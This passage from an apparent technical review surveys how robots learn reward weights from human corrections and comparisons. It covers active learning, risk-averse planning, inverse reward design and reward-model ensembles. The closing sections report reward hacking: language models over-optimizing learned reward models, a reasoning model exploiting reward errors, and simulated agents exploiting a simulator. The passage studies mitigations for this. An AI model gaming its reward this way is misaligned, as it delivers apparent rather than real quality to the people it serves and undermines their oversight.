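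In a simulation, Losey and colleagues found that using a full posterior instead of a point estimate reduced regret by about 11%. However, the robot with the full posterior planned with QMDP, which does not choose actions to gather information, so the comparison leaves out one of the main advantages of knowing what the robot is unsure about. The simulated person also corrected the robot whenever its position error passed a set limit, so the robot received useful information without having to look for it.

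The researchers' choice of step size for the point estimate probably reduced the difference further. They set it so that, with a simulated person who followed the observation model, the first updated estimate equalled the other robot's probability that the table weight was 1. The weight could only be 0 or 1, so this probability was also the posterior mean. The point-estimate learner therefore began with something close to the posterior mean, which is enough for a single choice. A strict MAP estimate would have stayed at 0 until the probability passed one half.

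The robot with the point estimate also used a simpler planner and observation model, so some of its extra regret may have come from those simplifications rather than from discarding the posterior.

Even so, the result counts against the claim that storing a distribution is enough to make a robot perform much better. The full posterior improved performance only slightly, and the researchers could calculate it only because they had restricted the problem to a point moving in a plane and two possible weights. If a user stands next to the robot and corrects every noticeable mistake, a good point estimate may be nearly as useful as the full posterior.

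### Mistakes that the robot cannot undo

Information that the robot will receive without any effort can still affect what it should do now, if it might otherwise commit too early. Suppose the robot can take a slightly longer path that postpones the choice between crossing the table and going around it. The extra length reduces the reward by 0.05, but the user will have said which route is better by the time the robot has to choose. The expected reward of this plan is about 0.16, compared with at most 0 for committing to either route immediately. A robot that plans with the mean and does not expect the estimate to change has no reason to take the longer path.

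Mistakes matter more when they are permanent. The preference perceptron's guarantee limits the average reward lost over many rounds, but it treats each round separately. If the robot spilled coffee into a laptop, the spill would also affect every later round in which the user needed the laptop.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms with regret guarantees assume that the learner can recover from every error. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) instead study decision problems where some errors are irreversible and the learner can ask for help. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in their setting also achieves sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per step approaches zero. This result concerns performance over a long period, so it does not determine how many questions a robot should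 ask on one trip with a cup of coffee.

### Learning and acting as one problem

Most methods for learning from corrections separate learning from planning, so the robot plans with weights that are likely to change, without accounting for how or when.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares this arrangement with assistance, in which a single policy both learns and acts. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is at work and can't yet answer questions. The robot doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs a crust, so it makes the crust and asks about the filling when she returns. It may never ask how to dispose of spoiled food, because that matters only if the ingredients have gone bad. If she helps with the cooking, the robot can also learn her choice of filling by watching what she picks up.

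A robot that had to finish learning the reward before starting work could not do this. It would have to wait for the person, ask about everything that might matter, or guess the filling. Shah and colleagues show that active reward learning, where the robot chooses its questions, corresponds to a special case of assistance in which all communication comes before any action.

Researchers formalize assistance as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward parameters. Losey and colleagues call this type of game the most general formulation of physical correction, because its solution specifies the best behaviour for both the person and the robot. For example, the person might push harder than necessary to make a preference obvious.

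Assistance games are difficult to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies used small two-dimensional grid worlds and about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the reward parameters, far too many to list with a probability for each. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to training AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the games explicitly include the assistant's uncertainty about the user's goal and the interaction between assistant and user.

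An assistant does not always need to store a posterior over the weights to act well in such a game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a setting where a person and an assistant interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only what the person does. The researchers measure the assistant's assistance regret, the reward that the pair lose compared with the best combination of policies in hindsight.

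In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person's preference may change from one round to the next, and the assistant's policy is a rule that maps each human action to a response. In the coffee task, a user might want the cup to cross the table when the table is clear and go around it when there are papers on it. The average of previous days' table weights would then be a poor guide to today's route. A rule that maps each kind of push to a route could work well, even if the robot never calculated the probability of any table weight.

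## Using uncertainty to learn faster

A robot that tracks its uncertainty about the reward weights can learn faster in two ways. It can take larger steps for uncertain weights and smaller steps for weights it has already learned, as the Kalman gain does. It can also choose situations in which the next correction will be informative.

### Choosing where to be corrected

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the robot learned the sum of the laptop and table weights from the first push, but not their difference. Another push in the same scene would give it mostly the same information, while a push in a scene with only the table would let it tell the two weights apart.

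Losey and O'Malley turn this idea into a rule. Before each round, the robot considers every environment it could use, including different starting positions for the arm. For each one it calculates the covariance it would have after the next correction, and it chooses the environment where that covariance is smallest:

E = argmin ‖P_new(E)‖

They measure size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. In the example, the norm is 1.00 after the first push. Repeating the scene leaves it at 1.00 to two decimal places, but a scene with only the table reduces it to 0.21.

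The robot can calculate this before the person touches the arm, because the covariance update uses the noise and the sensitivity H but not the correction. However, H depends on the robot's current estimate of the weights, so a poor estimate can make the forecast wrong.

Losey and O'Malley applied the rule to a simulated arm carrying coffee, varying first the laptop's position and then the arm's starting position. When the laptop was far from the planned path, small corrections did not change the laptop count. H was then close to zero, so the robot could not learn from that environment, regardless of the user's preference about laptops. The most informative positions were those where a small change in the weight would greatly change the best path's feature counts.

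They then added a table. When the robot was equally uncertain about both weights, it chose to start the arm between the two objects. When it was more uncertain about the table's weight, it chose to start closer to the table. The example below shows why, using invented numbers: a noise variance of 0.1, a sensitivity of 1 to an object next to the path, and a sensitivity of 0.5 to each object when the arm starts between them.

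| Start | Norm afterwards, variances 1 and 1 | Norm afterwards, laptop variance 0.01, table variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Far from both | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Next to the laptop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between the two | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Next to the table | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Starting between the objects is best in the first case only because the user can change the two counts separately. If every push changed both counts equally, the norm would not fall below 1.00.

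The rule treats all uncertainty as equally worth removing, even when the user so clearly dislikes the table route that almost no answer would change the robot's choice. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) point out that different weights can lead to the same best behaviour. They choose questions that reduce the largest error in behaviour, which made learning more efficient and the questions easier in their simulations.

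*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. The learner looks for the environment where the best policy under its current beliefs would lose the most reward on average, compared with knowing the true reward. In one example, an expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals. If the maze never changes, the expert always visits the same goal, and the learner cannot locate the others however many demonstrations it sees. Changing the maze can lead the expert to the other goals, which lets the learner locate them.

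### The three-way simulation

Losey and O'Malley tested both benefits in one simulation. A robot arm carried coffee in 48 possible environments, which differed in the arm's start and the positions of the laptop and table. They compared three learners:

- a preference perceptron, which received environments at random;
- a Kalman filter, which also received environments at random;
- the same filter with active learning, which chose each environment with the greedy rule.

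The simulated user knew the best trajectory but corrected only the waypoint with the largest error, moving it towards the matching waypoint on that trajectory. These corrections were biased, so they did not fit the filter's noisy-optimum model. The perceptron and the ordinary filter each ran 100 times, while the active learner ran once because its choices were deterministic.

The true weights were +1 for the laptop feature and −1 for the table feature. In one condition, the robot started with estimates of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 for each weight. In the other, it started with estimates of (+0.9, 0) and variances of 0.01 and 1, so it already had a good estimate of the laptop weight but little information about the table weight. The researchers measured estimate error, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the two weights, and total regret over all 48 environments.

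Both versions of the filter had lower estimate error and regret than the perceptron. When the robot started out equally unsure about both weights, Losey and O'Malley report that both versions learned faster than the perceptron, but they do not claim that active learning improved on the ordinary filter. They found active learning especially useful when the robot already understood one weight and was unsure about the other. One would expect this, since many random environments would produce corrections about the weight the robot already understood.

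The comparison with the perceptron is harder to interpret. To keep the step sizes comparable, the researchers set the perceptron's step in each round to the average of the filter's gains for the two weights, taken over all the filter's runs. The perceptron's steps therefore changed as learning progressed, but both weights had to share one step size when they needed different ones. For example, with variances of 0.01 and 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1, the filter's gains would be 0.09 and 0.91. Their average, 0.5, is more than five times too large for the weight that is nearly right and little more than half the right size for the other. A perceptron with a separately tuned step for each weight might have done much better, so the result does not show that the robot needs a full covariance matrix.

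The simulation had only two features, one pair of true weights and no human participants. The initial standard deviations also equaled the actual errors, which were 0.1 for the first estimate and 1 for the table estimate. For the perceptron and the ordinary filter, Losey and O'Malley calculated regret from the average estimate over the 100 runs. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so regret in a typical run may have been higher.

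### Asking for comparisons

A robot can also show a person two motions and ask which is better. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the robot construct each pair itself, choosing the one whose answer would remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed. In simulated driving, their method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions.

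Two years later, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found a flaw in this objective (*Asking Easy Questions*, 2019). It favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict, but an answer can be unpredictable because the person cannot tell the options apart. They proved that asking the person to compare a trajectory with itself achieves the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice because the optimizer usually failed to find such questions.

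They instead maximize information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

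Suppose half of all users would choose the route across the table with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the user's own uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, so the question provides the difference, about 0.71 bits. If the two routes differ by only a centimetre, the probabilities might be 0.52 and 0.48, and the question would provide about 0.001 bits. Volume removal rates the two questions equally because the robot assigns each answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

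Bıyık and colleagues tested the difference with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the motion learned from those questions.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses both the environment and the two motions a person is asked to compare. The robot samples different sets of weights from its posterior and plans the best motion for each. It then picks the pair of motions with the highest information gain and repeats this search across imagined environments. In one task, it rearranges objects on a virtual table and asks the person to compare two ways of carrying coffee past them.

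In a study with 25 people, Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two alternatives. One showed random motions in random environments. The other kept a posterior but generated motions only from its mean, with some random variation. Participants answered six questions per task. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding electronics, so they could compare the learned reward with a known one.

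| Median result | CRED | Random motions and environments | Motions from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences were statistically significant, except the one in tabletop accuracy between CRED and the random method. The comparison with the method based on the mean weights is especially relevant, because comparing two motions planned from one set of weights reveals little about which other weights are plausible. The mean-based method also used a fixed environment, but in simulations it did worse than CRED even when it could choose environments. The study provides evidence from human participants for choosing situations, which Losey and O'Malley's simulation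 could not, although the participants compared motions instead of correcting them.

### Questions about what earlier teaching missed

Active learning directs questions to where the posterior is wide, so it works badly if the posterior is narrow around the wrong weights. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*. A person who demonstrates how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup away from a laptop and forget to keep it away from people. The robot can then infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and it uses its first questions to correct that mistake.

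Their method starts from an earlier technique that divides the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find the underspecified features and a language model to find the irrelevant ones. The robot fits a Gaussian to the posterior from the demonstrations and then edits it:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and covariance.
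- For underspecified features, it discards both and makes the distribution flat.
- For irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero with a small variance, which is larger if the language model is less sure.

With this "informed prior", most of the uncertainty is in the underspecified features, so a robot that chooses questions by ordinary information gain will ask about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

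Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a utensil near a stove and one with coffee near a laptop and a person. Across 20 configurations, they varied which one or two features the demonstrations left underspecified. They scored each learner by the true reward of the motions it ranked highest. On average, the informed prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one stove configuration. When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded useful information and so started from a worse position.

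Twelve people then answered questions in the coffee scene, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. In each of the four conditions, they answered ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person. The table gives the effect of each component and the probability of a difference at least that large if the component had no effect.

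| Measure | Informed prior | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward recovered after ten questions | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of answering | No clear effect (p = 0.166) | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding the purpose of questions | No clear effect (p = 0.382) | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Feeling that questions covered what mattered | No clear effect (p = 0.323) | No clear effect (p = 0.113) |
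| Workload | No effect (p = 0.985) | Lower (p = 0.002) |

Each component improved the learned reward on its own, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. But the demonstrations came from a simulated teacher, and the researchers gave the robot the correct classification of the features. The study therefore shows how much the method helps when the classification is correct, but it doesn't measure how often that will be the case.

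In simulations with one underspecified feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because answers about that feature alone did not teach the robot how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. When participants ranked the four conditions, they showed no significant preference for explanations.

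### The effort of answering

Fewer questions do not necessarily mean less work, because each question may be harder. In the study by Merker and colleagues, the informed prior made each answer more useful and left the workload about the same. Explanations reduced the workload from 24.7 to 17.6 on a 100-point scale with the standard prior, and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the informed prior.

The researchers also compared the explained questions with an earlier experiment in which 12 other people gave demonstrations by guiding a robot's arm by hand. Physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was smaller when physical demand was excluded, at 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for demonstrations. Choosing between motions seems to take less physical effort than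 demonstrating them, but not clearly less mental effort.

A robot can also consider the burden a question puts on the user when deciding whether to ask it. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain, and their robot stops asking when even the best question has a negative net value. The designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the user's time is worth, which is difficult because a bit of information about the table might change every future route or none. Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the value of an answer in expected reward, and their robot asks only when that value exceeds a threshold. In simulated driving, it performed better and asked fewer questions than a robot that asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action.

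None of these studies measured the burden of the active corrections that Losey and O'Malley propose. Their simulation counted rounds, but a round in which the arm passes close to both the laptop and the table might need a more careful correction than one in open space.

### Looking one step ahead

The greedy rule considers only the next correction, so it may miss a better overall sequence. For information gain, Bıyık and colleagues prove that this loss is limited if the robot chooses from a finite set of questions. If the robot asks about 2.3 times as many questions as the best sequence contains, greedy choices provide at least 90% of that sequence's information. The proof does not cover the Frobenius norm.

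The guarantee also concerns information about the weights, not about what to do. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) give an example that can be pictured as 100 equally likely kinds of user, 99 of whom want the same route. Each question tests whether the user is one particular kind. Asking about the exceptional kind is enough to choose the route, but a greedy method that tries to identify the user's exact kind may need about 50 questions on average.

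Choosing each question greedily, by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the decision, can also fail. Suppose the laptop and table weights are each −1 or −2, independently and with equal probability, and the robot only needs to know whether they are equal, because then it should pass midway between the objects. Learning either weight alone leaves the chance of equality at one half, so a greedy robot assigns no value to either question, even though learning both weights would settle the decision. Golovin and colleagues prove that in such cases greedy information gain about the decision can require far more questions than the best plan. Their alternative gives a question credit for every pair of explanations it separates, provided the two call for different decisions. The number of questions it needs is guaranteed to stay within a factor of the best plan's, and that factor grows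 only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely explanation.

To simplify the calculation, Myers and colleagues have the robot value a question as if it could not ask another during the task, which makes it too pessimistic about later decisions. The robot also values actions as if it will soon know what the person wants, which makes it too optimistic. They argue that these errors may partly cancel, because the robot will probably ask again where its optimism is unjustified. The approach worked well in their experiments.

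### Performance during learning

A robot that seeks corrections near the table will sometimes carry coffee across it when the user would have preferred the detour. In Losey and O'Malley's method, the robot still follows the best trajectory for its current estimate of the weights, so it does not make deliberate mistakes. But it chooses starting points and environments where an error in that estimate changes the motion a lot.

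The regret measure records how well the robot's estimate after each correction would perform across all 48 environments, not how much reward the robot lost in the environments it chose for learning. An active learner could therefore have the lowest regret on this measure and still deliver coffee worse than the other learners during the first few trips.

Virtual environments, which Losey and O'Malley suggest as one place to collect corrections, avoid the danger to the real laptop. Merker and colleagues also showed people the robot's motions in simulation, because running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe without a filter. But if a filter removed the dangerous motions, people would see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained on their answers could overrate the motions they would have rejected.

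## Acting cautiously when no more corrections will come

Once the user stops correcting the robot, any remaining error in the weights affects every later trip. Losey and O'Malley propose that the robot should then keep away from whatever it is unsure about. While it is learning, the robot starts close to the table because the table weight is uncertain, but once the corrections end, it avoids the table for the same reason. The proposal assumes the robot should be risk-averse, since a risk-neutral robot would plan with the mean weights.

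### Planning for the worst plausible weights

For k weights, the robot lists 2k + 1 possible weight vectors. The first is the mean θ̂. The others come from adding each column of √P to the mean and subtracting it from the mean, where √P is a matrix that gives the covariance P when multiplied by itself. The robot then chooses the trajectory whose lowest reward over the list is highest:

ξ = argmax_ξ min_γ γ·Φ(ξ)

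Here γ ranges over the listed vectors. For example, after the user pushed the cup away from both the laptop and the table, the Kalman filter's posterior had mean −0.476 and variance 0.524 for each weight, with covariance −0.476 between them. The columns of √P are about (0.61, −0.39) and (−0.39, 0.61). The comparison below gives the rewards of the three coffee routes under the five vectors, with the path-length weight fixed at −1.

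| Weights (laptop, table) | Straight over the laptop | Detour across the table | Wide detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.48, −0.48 (the mean) | −0.98 | −1.03 | −1.00 |
| 0.13, −0.87 | −0.57 | −1.21 | −1.00 |
| −1.09, −0.09 | −1.39 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| −0.87, 0.13 | −1.17 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| −0.09, −1.09 | −0.79 | −1.36 | −1.00 |
| Lowest reward | −1.39 | −1.36 | −1.00 |

The straight route is narrowly the best under the mean weights. But the cautious robot takes the wide detour, because the detour's reward doesn't depend on either uncertain weight.

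A related rule subtracts one standard deviation from the mean reward:

score = θ̂·Φ − √(ΦᵀPΦ)

The term ΦᵀPΦ is the variance of the trajectory's reward under the posterior. This score is also a worst case, but over every weight vector within one standard deviation of the mean, not just the listed ones. Each such vector has the form θ̂ + √P u, where u has length at most 1, and gives the reward θ̂·Φ + u·(√PΦ). The reward is lowest when u has length 1 and points opposite to √PΦ. Since √PΦ has length √(ΦᵀPΦ), the lowest reward is θ̂·Φ − √(ΦᵀPΦ).

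In the list, u points along only one axis at a time, so the robot subtracts the largest entry of √PΦ rather than its full length. That entry can be as little as 71% of a standard deviation with two weights, and a third with nine. A robot that uses the list may become less cautious as the number of features grows. In the coffee example, the standard-deviation rule gives the three routes scores of −1.43, −1.40 and −1.00, so the robot still chooses the same route.

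Both rules use the correlation between the weights. A route with a laptop count of 0.8 and a table count of 0 loses 0.58 for uncertainty, while a route where both counts are 0.4 loses only 0.12, because the robot has a good estimate of the sum of the two weights. If the robot had kept the two variances without the covariance, it would have subtracted 0.41 from the second route and might have avoided it needlessly.

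### A shortcut that can remove the caution

The worst-case rule puts one optimization inside another. Planning software for a robot arm usually improves a trajectory in small steps and can get stuck at a local optimum. Losey and O'Malley found that the nested problem made this worse, so they reverse the order of the two optimizations. For each listed weight vector, the robot finds the highest reward any trajectory could achieve. It then picks the vector for which this maximum is lowest and plans as if that vector were the true one.

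The following example has two possible weight vectors and three plans.

| Features of the plan | Reward under (1, 0) | Reward under (0, 0.9) | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The true worst-case rule picks the third plan, which has a reward of at least 0.54 whichever weights are right. The shortcut compares the highest reward possible under each weight vector, 1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, and picks the second vector because its highest reward is lower. The best plan for that vector is (0, 1), which has zero reward if the first vector is right. The robot again plans for a single set of weights, so it has no reason to choose a compromise.

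In the coffee example, the shortcut removes the caution completely. The best available reward is lowest under the mean weights, at −0.98, so the robot plans with those weights and carries the cup over the laptop. Under the true worst-case rule, it would take the wide detour.

The shortcut works when only one weight is uncertain and its feature count is never negative. The lowest value of that weight then gives every trajectory its lowest reward, so both orders lead to the same plan. Losey and O'Malley's main illustration is close to this case. When their simulated robot was confident about the laptop but not about the table, the risk-averse plan avoided the table. When it was confident about both, the plan nearly matched the one for the mean weights. They show example paths but don't measure how much the caution raised or lowered the reward, and their comparison with the preference perceptron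 tests only learning.

The standard-deviation rule avoids the inner optimization without this loss, because a formula gives its worst case. The planner could still get stuck at a local optimum, but it would be optimizing the right objective.

### A stated reward as evidence

Losey and O'Malley's rule resembles one that researchers had developed for a different kind of evidence. A designer who writes down a reward function usually has certain situations in mind, and the function may be wrong in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as an observation about the true one. Their observation model is

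P(stated reward | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·Φ̃)

where Φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β sets how good the designer is at choosing rewards. A stated reward is more probable if it leads to behaviour that the true weights rate highly in that environment. As with corrections, the exact calculation needs a normalizer that is expensive to compute. One of their approximations acts as if the designer had given β demonstrations with feature counts Φ̃.

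In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so the designer never thinks about lava. Any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior. If the robot takes the stated reward literally, it assumes that lava carries no penalty.

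The researchers tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the terrain was lava, and counted how often the robot entered it. A robot using inverse reward design and worst-case planning entered lava less often than one that took its reward function literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot chose the target that both sensors recognized.

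In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. When the reward depended on a terrain classifier's output, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

No human designers took part. The researchers chose the stated rewards themselves, at random in some conditions, so the experiment does not test whether people state rewards the way the model assumes. The robot must also give some probability to a reward close to the true one.

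### Rewards need a reference point

Adding the same amount to a feature count on every route does not change which route a person prefers, but it can change which route a worst-case planner chooses. Suppose again that crossing the table saves 0.3 in path length and adds 1 to the table count, and that the table weight has mean −0.476 and standard deviation 0.724. If the table count is 1 for crossing and 0 for going around, subtracting one standard deviation gives scores of −0.90 for crossing and 0 for going around, so the robot goes around.

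Now suppose the designer subtracts 1 from both counts, perhaps by measuring how much of the table the cup avoids. Crossing has a count of 0, and its reward is certain to be 0.3. Going around has a count of −1, with a mean reward of 0.476 and a score of −0.25. The cautious robot now crosses the table because its rule treats a count of zero as safe, even though the choice of zero was arbitrary. A risk-neutral robot would go around under either way of counting.

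Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cautious planner has to compare each reward with the reward of something else. They tried three reference points:

- the robot's initial state, which makes staying put attractive when the robot is very uncertain;
- the average feature counts from the training environment, which makes the robot stay close to familiar behaviour;
- the rewards of all the other possible trajectories.

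The training feature counts worked best in a preliminary comparison, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They also found that taking the worst case at each step was more robust than taking it over a whole trajectory. The robot had only a limited sample of possible weights, and a whole-trajectory rule needs one sampled vector that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

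For a robot that learns from corrections, a natural reference point is the last trajectory that the user watched and did not correct. If ΔΦ is the difference in feature counts between a new trajectory and that one, the robot would subtract √(ΔΦᵀPΔΦ). It would then be cautious about departing from a route the user had accepted, even if that route crossed the table.

### Trading the average against the tail

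Planning for the worst case ignores how unlikely that case is. Suppose the table weight is +0.2 for 98% of users and −10 for the 2% who leave important papers on the table. With a laptop weight of −2, crossing the table has a reward of −0.78 for most users and −6.90 for the others, while the wide detour has a reward of −1.00 for everyone. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, and would still take it if only one user in a million left papers there.

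Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the worst case with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. They combine it with the ordinary average:

score = c × average reward + (1 − c) × CVaR

The designer chooses c between 0 and 1. At c = 1 the robot is risk-neutral, and at c = 0 it considers only the bad outcomes. In the papers example, crossing has an average reward of −0.90. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 2% at −6.90 and 3% at −0.78, so the CVaR is −3.23. The robot crosses only if c is above about 0.96. If one user in a million left papers on the table, the CVaR would be almost exactly −0.78 and the robot would cross for any value of c.

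The method works with any sampled posterior. For problems with a manageable number of states, Brown and colleagues turn it into a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Maximizing a percentile of the reward instead would be much harder to compute and would ignore how bad the outcomes below that percentile are.

One of the two simulated case studies models a factory machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The risk-neutral policy never replaced parts. The policy optimized for only the worst 1% of outcomes always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the two states before it. Intermediate values of c slightly lowered the average reward but greatly improved the bad outcomes.

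In the other case study, a robot saw one demonstration that kept to white squares and avoided red ones, and then had to act in a region the demonstration hadn't covered. The most cautious policy again depended on the reference point. It avoided red completely when the robot compared its reward with the demonstrator's, but took a short cut through a red square when the robot used the absolute reward. White squares might also have negative reward, and a longer route crossed more of them.

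Both versions did better than two earlier methods on average reward and on bad outcomes. But Brown and colleagues measured this across the posterior, so the results show that the planning works but not that the posterior is right. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions, which a robot arm needs.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

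When the reward is a neural network, an ensemble can replace the posterior. Most of the experiments use language models, which developers train to score well on a reward model learned from human preferences. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. This is called over-optimization. Like the planner choosing among 100 routes, the training favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

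In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of human judges, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of those preferences to imitate human disagreement.

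They first tested best-of-n sampling, which generates up to 12,500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The ensembles improved the final answers by up to about 30% over a single reward model without label noise, and by up to about 75% with it. There was no over-optimization in either condition when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized variance. Using the mean led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy, since one model with a badly inflated score can pull the average up.

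Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty for moving away had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered noticeably.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three ways of combining scores are versions of one formula:

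effective reward = −τ log E[exp(−R/τ)]

The expectation is over the models' scores R, and the constant τ sets how pessimistic the robot or language model should be. The formula approaches the mean score when τ is very large and the minimum when τ is near zero. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Losey and O'Malley's rule is similar but bases its penalty on the standard deviation instead of the variance, so doubling every feature count doubles the penalty rather than quadrupling it.

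The Gaussian version can go wrong when a few models' scores differ greatly from the rest, such as when eight of ten models give a motion a score of 1 and the other two give it −1.

| τ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance / 2τ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

A value of −2.60 is lower than any model's score, so nothing in the ensemble supports it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, which have too few scores to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

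### When every model makes the same mistake

A disagreement penalty can only detect errors that differ between models. Suppose five models all overrate a motion by 2, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Taking the minimum of their scores lowers the result by about 0.12 on average, so almost all of the error remains. Searching for high-scoring motions makes this worse, because the penalty steers the search away from motions the models disagree about and towards those they all overrate.

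Coste and colleagues' five models were likely to share errors because they started from the same pretrained model, used the same data, and differed only in the initial values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Hahami and colleagues report that another early study, by Eisenstein and colleagues, also found that ensembles help but their members can share failure modes. In that study, taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Eisenstein and colleagues got better results when they pretrained each member separately, which takes far more computation than retraining a final layer.

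Hahami and colleagues list methods from 2025 that build caution into the reward model itself, either by training it to be pessimistic or by making it output a distribution for each answer. But pessimism at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model close to its reference behaviour during offline training made it exploit errors in the reward more (reward hacking) when training continued online.

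In simulated control tasks, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two signals: disagreement between five value estimates and disagreement between three simulated human annotators. The agent divides its estimated value μ by a number that grows with both:

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here σ_m and σ_h are the standard deviations of the value estimates and of the annotators' ratings, and λ, α and β are constants. On a small grid with a misleading reward of +4 at a trap and a reward of +10 at the goal, ordinary learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode. The discount reduced this to about zero. Using only the disagreement among value estimates gave 4 visits, and using only the disagreement among annotators gave 9. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without acting on them gave 13.5 visits.

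The value estimates in the ensemble could all converge on the false reward, so disagreement among the annotators provided a warning that the ensemble did not. But the simulation made one annotator especially inconsistent at the traps, so it tested only whether an agent can use such a warning. Real people might agree with each other about a misleading reward. The cautious agent's average true return was −4.0, exactly the total for 40 steps at −0.1 each, so the agent may have avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

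Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots. In one, standard methods reached scores around 350 by exploiting the simulator, while the discounted agent stayed near 110, the level Singha had set as normal walking.

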